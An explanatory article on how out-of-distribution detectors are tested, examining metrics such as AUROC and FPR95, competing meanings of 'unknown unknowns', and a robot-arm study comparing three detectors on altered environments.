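# Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in the evaluation of out-of-distribution detectors

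## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it tested?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike the data a machine-learning system was trained on. A distribution describes which kinds of cases a source produces and how often it produces each. A case is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier, if it comes from a different one. A detector is a rule that scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The designers decide what happens next. For example, a robot might stop, or a doctor might look at the scan. Medical use is a common motivation for these detectors, since a model that sorts certain skin lesions may, once in a clinic, receive a photograph of a different skin condition or of healthy skin.

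### Why a model answers anyway

A classifier cannot decline to answer unless someone designs it to. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, traces this to the "closed set assumption" that the training and test data contain the same fixed list of classes. A model trained only on cats and dogs will therefore label a fox "cat" or "dog".

The network often gives the fox a probability well above one half for one class, which does more harm than an uncertain answer would. For each class the network computes a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With logit *a* for dog and *b* for cat, the probability of dog is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Logits of 4 and 1 give dog 95%, but so do logits of −4 and −7, because only the gap between the two matters. So the network can give one class a high probability even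 when the evidence for both is very weak, as long as it is less weak for that class. The exponential also grows fast, so a modest gap is enough for near-certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

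### A score and a threshold

The same probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own, but it can still work as a detector because it is useful for comparing inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest class probability as their score and treated low values as signs of an out-of-distribution input. Noise images averaged 91%, but in about nine of every ten pairings of a digit with a noise image, the digit had the higher probability.

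Another approach measures how far a new image is from the training images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran every training image through a network and treated the list of numbers from its next-to-last layer, scaled to length one, as a point. For each new image, they measured the distance from its point to the k-th nearest training point, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The detector flags the image as OOD if this distance is large. The method assumes that OOD inputs land far from the training points. If the network puts foxes where it puts the dogs it was trained on, the distance is small and the detector does not flag them.

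Both scores need a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets one for the distance score by computing the same distance for each of the n reference cases, sorting the results from smallest to largest, and taking the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the false alarm rate the user will accept. With 50,000 cases and α = 5%, that is the 47,500th distance. Sun and colleagues also chose a threshold that lets about 95% of ID data pass, without using any OOD data. Users can therefore set a threshold without knowing what might go wrong, but this controls only the false alarm rate, not how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

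### What counts as different

For a model trained on sharp pictures of cats and dogs, a fox is a new class, while a blurred photograph of a dog is a known class under changed conditions, which the literature calls covariate shift. Both are OOD by the definition given at the start, but much image research uses a narrower one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs some 40 methods on common data, counts the blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer and the system should give it. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), however, cites work from 2020 that counted every image under changed conditions as OOD. Whether a detector is scored as correct for flagging the blurred dog therefore depends on the paper's definition.

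The detectors do not separate new classes from changed conditions either. All those examined in *ImageNet-OOD* reacted to both, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that methods meant to find new classes rely so heavily on changed conditions that they easily flag familiar classes in unfamiliar settings. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. The broader definition, which includes changed conditions, seems more useful for a robot, since it can fall on a slippery floor even when no new class of object is present.

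Outliers also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues call other photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples, near outliers, and digits, textures and scenery far outliers. Near outliers are usually harder to detect. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the nearest-neighbour detector scored a random outlier as more unusual than a random ID image 71% of the time for the near group and 90% for the far group. However, the benchmark's designers grouped the ImageNet outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them, because with a thousand classes it is hard to say which outliers are near in meaning. Detectors would therefore be expected to do worse on the near group.

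### The usual test

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming the field and introducing its testing method, which has changed little. The tester takes in-distribution cases that the model did not train on, chooses one or more sets of outliers, runs the detector on all of them, and measures how well its scores separate the two groups.

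The outliers usually come from another public dataset whose classes do not occur in the training data. Images that overlap with the training data have to be removed. Zhang and colleagues, for example, removed 1,203 images from one outlier set because they overlapped with CIFAR. Valdenegro-Toro describes an easier method, which is to leave a class or two out of training and use those classes as the outliers.

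Testers can also create outliers by deliberately changing an input or an environment. Such a change is called a perturbation, and all the cases that one kind of change produces form a perturbation family. For a robot that moves boxes, every trial with added weight belongs to the same family, whether the box is a hundred grams or five kilos heavier. The image collection ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) injects nine kinds of anomaly into running environments and scores detectors on each.

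Most detectors have settings to adjust, such as k above, and some are trained on sample outliers. The OOD data used for either purpose are called tuning outliers. Test outliers should be used only for scoring. According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier papers used test outliers to choose their settings, which makes the results too optimistic. They also criticise the first version of their own benchmark because its training and test outliers shared classes, so a detector could score well by recognising classes it had already been trained to treat as outliers.

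### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error. The false alarm rate is the share of ID cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD cases that it lets through. Suppose a tester has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD cases, and sets the threshold from the ID cases alone so that 950 of them pass. If the detector also lets 300 of the OOD cases through, its false alarm rate is 5% and its miss rate is 30%.

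| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ID cases | 50 | 950 |
| 1,000 OOD cases | 700 | 300 |

The false alarm rate is 5% by construction. The miss rate is 30%, which can be measured only by testing on outliers. This miss rate is realistic. At the same setting, the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, with ordinary training, missed 29% of outliers on average over five outlier sets for CIFAR-10, with rates between 18% and 48% on the individual sets.

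Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of ID cases flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD case scores higher than a random ID case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The table limits the AUROC to a range. Of the million possible pairs of one OOD and one ID case, 700 × 950 = 665,000 are certainly in the right order, since the OOD case is above the threshold and the ID case is below it. Another 300 × 50 = 15,000 are certainly in the wrong order. Detectors with the same results at this threshold can therefore have AUROCs as different as 0.665 and 0.985.

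A detector with a high AUROC can still make confident mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and got an AUROC of 0.97, but the detector rated some of the clothes as no more unusual than any digit.

The other common figure is FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Its meaning depends on which class a paper counts as positive. Most image work counts ID cases as positive, so FPR95 is the share of OOD cases missed when the threshold lets 95% of ID cases pass, which is 30% in the example. Other papers count OOD cases as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID cases flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD cases. In the example, catching 950 outliers instead of 700 would require a stricter threshold, which would raise false alarms from 50 to perhaps 400 and give the same detector an FPR95 of 40% on the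 same data. AUROC is the same under both definitions, since swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, pointed out this mismatch between published benchmarks, and *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. Two papers from May 2026 still use different definitions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* defined FPR95 as the share of OOD cases accepted, while *What Information Matters?*, a paper on graph data, defined it as the share of ID cases flagged.

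Under the second convention, the test outliers determine the threshold, as they do in *OOD-RL-Bench*, but those outliers aren't available when a detector is used in the field. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting one threshold from ID data, or from separate tuning outliers, and keeping it for every test set. They tried this with two detectors for CIFAR-10, each set to a 5% false alarm rate. ODIN, a refinement of the highest-probability score, missed 4% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet (more photographs of objects) and 51% of those from SVHN (house numbers). The other detector, SNGP, missed 14% and 5%. The choice of test outliers can therefore greatly change a detector's miss rate at a single threshold, and can change which detector does better. ODIN did worse on house numbers even though they are usually grouped as far outliers, which should be easy to detect. Part of the contrast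 may come from the image files, since Zhang and colleagues excluded some older versions of such image sets because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect.

The proportion of OOD inputs in a test is also chosen for convenience. In the table, 700 of 750 alarms are genuine. If only one input in a thousand were OOD in actual use, with the same error rates, only about one in 72 alarms would be genuine.

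### Known and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made famous the vocabulary for what a tester has and has not thought of. At a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002, a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there was no evidence of a direct link. Rumsfeld replied that reports of something not having happened always interested him. He said that there are things we know we know and things we know we do not know, but that "there're also unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know" (CNN, *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). He declined to say whether the Iraqi case was an unknown unknown when asked.

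By then, the phrases were more than thirty years old in weapons engineering. In 1968, Lieutenant General William B. Bunker divided the technical problems of developing complex weapons systems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and contractors soon shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks".

For a detector, a known unknown is a kind of departure from the training data that the people building or testing the system have described without knowing whether or when it will occur. For example, an engineer might list fog as a hazard for a self-driving car without knowing whether the car will ever encounter it. An unknown unknown is a kind of departure that none of those people have described, although some machine-learning authors use the phrase for what the model, rather than its makers, is unaware of.

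## Why does a perturbation become a known unknown once it is defined?

Testing a detector on unknown unknowns requires choosing test cases, which usually means describing them. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on a simulated robot arm trained to pick up a box and carry it to a target. The environment was altered in five ways, for instance by making the box twenty times as heavy or replacing it with a sphere. The paper acknowledges that, strictly speaking, such perturbations "turn into known unknowns as soon as they are defined". It still uses them as stand-ins for unknown unknowns, on the grounds that the training had not covered them and that a test on true unknown unknowns is impossible.

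The remark that a perturbation becomes a known unknown once it is defined is partly a truism. When an engineer writes "heavy box" on a list, only the engineer's knowledge changes. The robot has still never lifted a heavy box, and the detector would still give the box the same score. Whether the engineer's new knowledge matters for the test depends on whose ignorance "unknown" refers to.

### Unknown to whom?

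Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an unknown for the engineers of a self-driving car need not be one for the car, or for a particular model inside it. Suppose a car has one model for traffic signs and another for pedestrians. Pedestrians are unknown to the sign model, but the car as a whole can still detect them. Snow can be an unknown unknown for a car that never trained for it because snow is rare where it drives, even though its engineers know what snow is. Madala and Do's example of an unknown unknown for the engineers is an imagined collision with a pedestrian in a reflective costume, which the engineers had never seen and so had not allowed for.

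Researchers who study how artificial agents cope with novelty mostly define it without mentioning testers. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that the US defence research agency DARPA, in its SAIL-ON programme, counts a situation as novel if it violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) separates novelty in the world from novelty in what the agent observes and in the agent's own state. For example, a heavier box is new in the world from the start, but a robot that senses only positions and movements observes nothing new until it tries to lift the box. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines novelty relative to the environment, because otherwise nobody could compare two agents with different histories on the same novelty.

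Under any of these definitions, a tester can deliberately create a novel situation. The evaluator's knowledge matters only if "unknown" means unknown to people, and Haider and colleagues sometimes use the word that way and sometimes mean unknown to the agent. In a footnote they apply "unknown" to any situation that did not occur during the agent's training, which would make the heavy box unknown until someone retrains the robot. Their remark about defining a perturbation concerns what the evaluator knows. Elsewhere they call a situation a known unknown if the robot could have encountered it in the training environment but explored too little, and they reserve "unknown unknown" for changes to the environment after training. So when they defend their stand-ins by saying that the training had not covered them, they show only that the stand-ins are new to the robot, which was never in doubt.

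### Three technical meanings

Machine-learning and safety researchers draw the line between known and unknown unknowns in at least three ways.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses "unknown unknowns" for cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence, and "known unknowns" for cases where its confidence is low. Its example is a firm that filters web pages for hate speech so that advertisements do not appear beside it. People usually look for a filter's mistakes by checking the pages on which it is least certain, so they miss the pages on which it is certain and wrong. Those may include rare forms of hate speech that the builders did not consider. The paper mentions hatred of dwarves and of data miners, both real cases. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) adopted this meaning for an algorithm that searches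 for such errors, and Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* uses it too. In this sense only an error can be an unknown unknown, so a very strange input that the model happens to label correctly does not qualify.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, use three datasets to test a detector. They fit it to tell ordinary data from one set of outliers and score it on a different set, then rotate the datasets through these roles and average the results. If "unknown unknown" means an outlier that played no part in the setup, the same images are known unknowns in one run and unknown unknowns in another, even though the researchers knew all the datasets from the start.

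Safety engineers define unknown unknowns relative to the design process. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise in a road vehicle when nothing has broken, such as when an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a car. An early edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Haider and colleagues explain the standard's unknown unknowns as input conditions that nobody considered at design time and that could lead to harmful behaviour. Under the full standard that replaced the early edition, ISO (2022), what counts as unknown can change over time, since developers may be unaware of a gap in a specification at one stage of a system's life and aware of it later.

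The 2019 edition makes a point similar to the remark about definitions, that every hazardous scenario developers detect moves from the unknown unsafe area to the known unsafe one. Madala and Do write that unknown unknowns mostly become known unknowns once exposed, though with enough expertise they can become plain knowledge.

### One white dog

Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example that shows how much these meanings differ. A classifier learns from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may rely on colour rather than noses and whiskers. Such a model would classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

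| Meaning of "unknown unknown" | Does the white dog qualify? | What would change that? |
|---|---|---|
| The model errs with high confidence | Yes | Retraining on dogs of more colours |
| Nobody used such cases to set up the detector | Only if the tuning outliers contained no white dogs | Adding white dogs to the tuning outliers |
| Nobody considered the condition at design time | Only if the team overlooked dogs of other colours | One person raising it in a meeting |
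| Nobody anywhere has thought of it | No | Nothing |

If an engineer adds "white dogs" to the list of hazards and does nothing else, white dogs become a known unknown in the design sense. They remain an unknown unknown in the sense used by Attenberg and colleagues, because the model still answers "cat" with the same confidence. Conversely, if the model wrongly answers "dog" with 55% confidence for an animal that no one on the team has heard of, the error is a known unknown in Attenberg and colleagues' sense but an unknown unknown in the design sense.

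So the remark by Haider and colleagues is true when "unknown" means unknown to the people who write the definition. It is false when the word refers to the model's confident errors, because a digit classifier that is confident about random noise stays just as confident after people learn of the error.

Madala and Do would probably call the white dog an "unknown known" for the engineers rather than an unknown unknown. They use the term for something that people know about but fail to take into account. Their example is a team that never considered pedestrians' race because it assumed the model would recognise everyone. The distinction has some practical value, because engineers who spent an hour with a checklist might well think of white dogs but would be much less likely to think of the reflective costume.

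### The argument in steps

In the sense given earlier, an "unknown unknown" is a kind of departure from the training data that nobody building or testing the system has described. The argument that nobody can test for unknown unknowns is then as follows.

1. To specify a test in advance, someone building or testing the system has to choose the cases or write a procedure that produces them.
2. To include a kind of case on purpose, that person has to describe the kind.
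3. A kind that one of these people has described is not an unknown unknown.
4. Therefore nobody can deliberately put an unknown unknown into a test specified in advance.
5. Therefore the results of such a test do not show how well the detector will do on unknown unknowns.

The words "on purpose" in step 2 are necessary because unknown unknowns can get into a test by accident. A tester who downloads a million photographs from the web has described where they come from, but some of them may show things the tester never imagined.

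Steps 1 to 4 seem sound, but step 5 does not follow from them. A detector computes its score from the input, which does not include whether anyone has described that kind of input. If detectors did equally well on described and undescribed kinds, a test on the described ones would give the right answer for both. Step 5 therefore needs a reason to expect a difference. One possible reason is that knowledge of the test cases can influence the detector. Another is that the kinds of change people describe may be unlike the kinds that occur. There are therefore three arguments to examine, one from meaning (steps 1 to 4 alone), one from information and one from sampling.

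The argument from meaning is correct that nobody can write down an example of something they have not conceived, but this limit applies to a particular person at a particular time. A person cannot list the English words they do not know, yet someone else can measure their vocabulary quite well by testing them on words from random pages of a dictionary. Whether anything similar is possible for detectors depends on the other two arguments.

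### What the builders know about the test

A detector's design can reflect knowledge of the test cases. Haider and colleagues recommend that designers work out how unknown events could show up in a given task, then build a detector for those types of event. This is sensible engineering, but if the same people write the test from the same analysis, they mostly learn whether the detector does what they built it to do. In the robot-arm study, three of the paper's five authors had earlier developed one of the three detectors. Nothing suggests that they chose the perturbations to suit it, but people who have spent a year or two on a detector have ideas about what it responds to.

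Tuning a detector on a perturbation is a more direct way of making it known. A detector fitted to separate in-distribution data from one set of outliers can learn the peculiarities of that set, which is why Shafaei and colleagues test it on a different set. Haider and colleagues went further and set their thresholds using only in-distribution data, reasoning that the perturbations would count as unknown unknowns only if nobody had examples of them beforehand.

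Published scores also let the test outliers influence which detectors later teams build on, even if no team tunes on those outliers. Suppose ten teams each build a detector, the public test has five perturbation families, and each detector has an even chance of catching each family, with all outcomes independent. A given detector catches at least four of the five with probability 6/32, or about 19%. The probability that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (26/32)¹⁰, or about 87%. Later teams will build on that detector, yet its chance of catching a sixth family is still one half.

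Ordinary precautions can reduce all of this. The builders freeze the detector, and a separate group chooses the perturbations, keeps them secret, and scores the detector once. This removes most of the problem for a single test. But builders and testers read the same papers, so the secret list will probably include perturbations the builders already know, such as fog. The list also becomes less secret over time, because the next team can learn something about it from each published score.

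### Which changes come to mind

Even if the builders know nothing about the test and the detector is frozen, the testers can list only the perturbations they have thought of. According to the sampling argument, these are not a random sample of the perturbations that will occur.

Let *p* be the share of future OOD cases that belong to kinds on the list, *m*₁ the detector's miss rate on those cases, and *m*₂ its miss rate on all the others. The overall miss rate is

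*m* = *p* · *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *m*₂.

The test can at best estimate *m*₁, and only if the testers mix the kinds in roughly the proportions in which they will occur. With *p* = 0.8 and *m*₁ = 10%, the overall miss rate could be anything from 8%, if the detector catches every case off the list, to 28%, if it misses them all. The test doesn't narrow the miss rate on the unforeseen cases, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. In practice nobody knows *p* either. A larger test makes the estimate of *m*₁ more precise but doesn't help estimate *p* or the miss rate on unforeseen cases.

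Detectors do not necessarily do worse on unforeseen changes. Some of these changes are so large that almost any detector would catch them. But people tend to think of changes they can see and name, and they choose sensors and features with those same changes in mind. A change that the designers never thought of may therefore also be one that their sensors barely register.

Attenberg and colleagues provide some evidence that the errors people find depend on how they search. They paid online workers to submit pages that a classifier got wrong, mainly hoping for hate speech that it had passed as harmless. In the first designs, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers got the errors they wanted only after splitting the task in two and changing the payments. With the new payments, workers found many confident errors,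 whereas a random check spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels found mostly low-confidence errors. The payments explain part of this difference, since they rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. A detector's misses might also behave differently from a classifier's errors. Still, neither collection would have been a representative sample of the errors the classifier makes in daily use.

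Lakkaraju and colleagues, citing work by Attenberg and colleagues, assume that errors from biased training data concentrate in particular regions, as the white dogs do. This makes the sampling problem worse, because any large test would hit some of the errors if they were scattered evenly. A test set without white dogs shows none of these errors, however many pictures of black dogs it contains. Finding them depends on how many kinds of case the test includes, and the test omits the kinds nobody listed.

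Random generation does not get around this. A program can draw a box's weight at random between one gram and fifty kilos, but it will never put a magnet under the table unless someone has written magnets into it. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out more generally that infinitely many situations could count as unknown. It rejects testing on an arbitrarily chosen other dataset and instead generates images under constraints that specify what counts as out-of-distribution. The resulting tests are harder, but they still depend on a description of the unknown. The vocabulary test worked because a dictionary includes the words the person does not know, but no such list exists for the ways the world can differ from a training set.

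### Can an outsider choose the test?

One might object to step 3 because it counts the testers among the people whose knowledge matters. If "unknown" meant unknown to the builders, an outsider could already test a detector on unknown unknowns.

This is a good reason to use outsiders. If a detector catches most of what a hostile stranger devises, it can handle changes its makers did not plan for, which a test by the makers cannot show. The workers whom Attenberg and colleagues paid were outsiders of this sort. But such a test measures the miss rate only on changes that outsiders think of, and inferring the miss rate on changes that will actually occur is as uncertain as before. Ten outsiders from different trades would probably be better than one, since their lists would differ, but we cannot tell how much better from the lists alone.

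### Can one know the type without the instance?

Another objection is that people are rarely as ignorant as the phrase "unknown unknown" suggests. An engineer may know that sensors fail without knowing which fault will affect which sensor. Haider and colleagues rely on this idea when they ask designers to understand how unknown events could appear in a task. They add that designers are not being asked to define the specific events, which is impossible by definition.

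Whether an outlier counts as a known unknown depends on how broadly its type is described. "Something unlike the training data" covers every possible outlier, so under that description there are no unknown unknowns. If a description must specify the exact pixels, every future photograph is unforeseen. Neither extreme helps a tester. A type is useful when it is specific enough for someone to construct cases from it, and when the detector responds to those cases much as it would to others of that type.

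"Sensor fault" meets the first condition but may well fail the second. It covers both a dead sensor that reads zero all day, which is easy to notice, and one that drifts by a tenth of a degree a week, which is hard to notice. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) shows the same problem with images. At least seven detectors had reported near-perfect scores at telling the photographs of CIFAR-10 from the house numbers of SVHN, so that test did not separate them. A search for variations of the test images that the detectors would miss showed that the detectors differed in robustness. House numbers are about as well described as a type of outlier can be, yet the standard test set did not establish how the detectors would perform on other images of house numbers.

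Knowing the type of perturbation narrows what is unforeseen, sometimes by a lot. An engineer who has listed sensor faults as a type can test twenty of them, but any faults the engineer didn't think of remain untested.

### Before or after the event

Nobody can therefore write a test in advance that contains the unknown unknowns and be sure that it represents them. This argument depends on the test being written in advance. If the builders freeze a detector, deploy it, and store every input with its score, they can also test it on events that no one foresaw. When such an event happens months later, someone can describe it, look up the stored score, and record a hit or a miss. The detector will have scored the event before anyone described it. The sampling problem also shrinks, at least for that place and period, because the cases are ones that occurred there.

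ISO 21448 similarly separates known scenarios from unknown ones. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), it requires developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistics-based testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is sufficiently low. One example target in the standard is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour, which doesn't require developers to specify beforehand what might go wrong.

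This way of testing is slow, and it misses any outlier that both the detector and the staff overlook. Once the developers use a surprising outlier to improve the detector, it becomes a known unknown for the next version, and they have to wait for a new one to test that version.

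## What did the robot-arm study do with its stand-ins, and what did it find?

Few researchers can wait months for a real surprise, so most build stand-ins. Haider and colleagues used five changes to their robot arm's environment as stand-ins, tested three detectors on them, and scored the results in two ways. The detectors were almost equal on the usual score. The second score measured whether the warnings came in time to prevent harm, and on that score the detectors differed more and all three looked much worse.

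### The arm and the five changes

The simulated arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. At each step the policy, the trained program that controls the arm, receives 25 numbers giving the positions and movements of the gripper and the box, plus the goal. It returns four numbers that move the gripper. The policy learned by trial and error over three million steps. The box's starting position and the goal varied between episodes, but the box's size, weight and shape stayed the same.

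The study then froze the policy and ran it for 100 episodes in the ordinary environment and 100 in each of five altered ones. The five changes were doubling the box in every dimension, making it twenty times as heavy, replacing it with a sphere, starting it close to the edges of the table, and making it slide sideways at 25 centimetres a second.

They called an episode critical if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than ten centimetres onto the table. To find out whether a warning could have helped, they recreated each critical episode from the same starting conditions and stopped the arm one step before the fall, then two steps before, and so on, until stopping it prevented the fall.

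| Environment (100 episodes each) | Successes | Critical events | Preventable by stopping the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 | 0 | – |
| Bigger box | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 |

To prevent a fall, the arm had to stop on average between 10 and 20 steps beforehand, depending on the change. Stopping prevented fewer than half of the falls with the moving box, presumably because the box keeps sliding after the arm stops. With the heavier box there were 82 successes and 30 critical events, so in at least 12 episodes the arm dropped the box and still delivered it.

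These numbers would have been hard to guess beforehand. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an article from the institute where the study's authors work, described a hypothetical robot that had learned to stack cubes. It suggested that the robot might well manage a bigger cube and that a sphere would be the real problem. In the experiment, the robot succeeded 14 times with the bigger box and 56 times with the sphere. The experiment's task was not stacking, and a box twice as wide may be hard to grip. Still, it seems that specialists can misjudge which of two changes will do more harm, even when they have already thought of both.

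### Three causes of the unknown

Haider and colleagues give three reasons why a situation may be unknown to an agent. The environment may have changed since training. The agent may have explored too little of the training environment to encounter the situation. Or it may have learned too little from what it encountered, for instance because the model was too small or because later training overwrote what it had learned earlier.

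The study tests only changed environments. It counts gaps in exploration or learning as known unknowns, since someone could in principle uncover them in the training environment.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make a similar division and illustrate it with a car that reads traffic signs. If the car was built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside its intended operating conditions. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images, and the model may fail to learn another sign because of how its developers set up the training. The developers surely know that China has traffic signs. So they can list some changes at the start, such as a Chinese sign or a heavy box, that no search of the training environment would have revealed.

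Starting the box near the edge of the table, one of the five changes, also fits the study's category poorly. It leaves the physics unchanged, and a clumsy push during training could have put the box there. That looks more like a gap in exploration, which is a known unknown by the study's own definition. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates states that an agent seldom met in training from environments that respond differently to its actions. By that division, the edge positions are seldom-met states, while the other four changes alter how the environment responds. This matters for the results because one of the three detectors measures only how the environment responds.

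### Three detectors from three ideas of similarity

Deciding whether a situation is unknown requires a measure of how similar it is to training. The strictest rule treats everything that did not occur in training as unknown, which permits strong claims about safety but does not allow the agent to generalise. Haider and colleagues therefore list seven looser measures. They did not build detectors from four of these, which are based on whether two situations differ only in a parameter such as friction, have the same meaning, have the same expected future reward, or involve the same task. Some of these would be hard to use in any case, since an agent usually receives no reward signal once deployed and nobody has a general measure of meaning. They built a detector from each of the other three measures and fitted it to 100 ordinary episodes.

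The nearest-state detector checks each step separately, measuring the straight-line distance between that step's 25 numbers and the closest states in the training data. A box near the edge of the table has unusual coordinates from the first step, but a heavy box does not, because its weight isn't one of the 25 numbers.

The sequence detector uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier steps, to predict the next few states, and its score is the prediction error. The network does not receive the arm's commands.

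The third detector, PEDM (Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model), compares how the environment responds to commands. Three of the study's authors had helped develop it, and Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

1. Five neural networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and the command. Each trains on a different random resample of the data.
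2. For every number in the next state, each network gives a mean and a variance, so its prediction is a spread of possibilities.
3. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and measures how far each lies from the state that actually follows.
4. The smallest of these errors is the score. One good prediction out of 1,000 is enough for PEDM to accept the step as ordinary.

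Suppose the policy tells the gripper to rise two centimetres while holding the box. If the box is so heavy that it slips, all 1,000 predictions of its position will probably be too high, and the score will increase.

The 2023 paper also tried scoring each step by how much the predictions vary. On a pole-balancing task this gave an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.96 for scoring by the smallest error. The authors suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake, so their predictions vary little even when they are wrong. They compared the scoring rules on the same severe disturbances they used to test the detector. The test outliers may therefore have influenced PEDM's design, although its thresholds came from ordinary data alone.

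### Almost equal at telling changed from unchanged

The first evaluation in the robot-arm study follows common practice in machine learning by counting every step in the ordinary environment as ID and every step in an altered one as OOD, whether or not anything went wrong. Averaged over the five changes to the environment, the AUROC was 0.90 for the nearest-state detector, 0.89 for the sequence detector and 0.90 for PEDM.

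All three detectors did worst on the heavier box and the box near the edge. The heavier-box result is weaker evidence against the detectors than it seems, because the steps before the gripper touches the box count as OOD even though they look exactly like those in an ordinary episode. If such steps made up 44% of the heavy-box steps and a detector separated all the others perfectly, its AUROC would be 1 − 0.44/2 = 0.78, which is what PEDM scored.

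The study also reports FPR95, defined here as the share of ordinary steps flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the steps from an altered environment. By this measure, the sequence detector did best on the heavier box (0.76, against 0.86 and 0.87), and PEDM did best on the box near the edge. By AUROC, PEDM was narrowly best on the heavier box, and the nearest-state detector was best on the box near the edge. So for two of the five changes, the best detector depends on which of these two standard measures is used.

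### Warnings that come too late

The second evaluation tests whether an alarm came early enough to prevent harm, which requires a fixed threshold. Haider and colleagues set one for each detector so that 99% of the data from a separate set of ordinary episodes passed without an alarm. An alarm counts as a true positive only if it comes before the last step at which stopping the arm would have prevented the fall. A late alarm or no alarm counts as a miss.

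By this standard, the average true positive rates were 0.52 for the nearest-state detector, 0.55 for the sequence detector and 0.65 for PEDM. The table compares the two evaluations, with the true positive rates converted back into numbers of episodes.

| Change | AUROC: nearest-state | AUROC: sequence | AUROC: PEDM | In time: nearest-state | In time: sequence | In time: PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
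| Bigger box | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 43 of 52 | 49 of 52 | 51 of 52 |
| Heavier box | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Sphere | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 21 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Box near the edge | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Moving box | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 12 of 68 | 22 of 68 | 20 of 68 |

The two evaluations differ clearly for the sphere. By AUROC, all three detectors separated its steps almost perfectly from ordinary ones, but the nearest-state and sequence detectors often raised the alarm only after the fall. AUROC includes the steps after the fall, when a warning is useless and a sphere rolling about on the floor may be easy to recognise.

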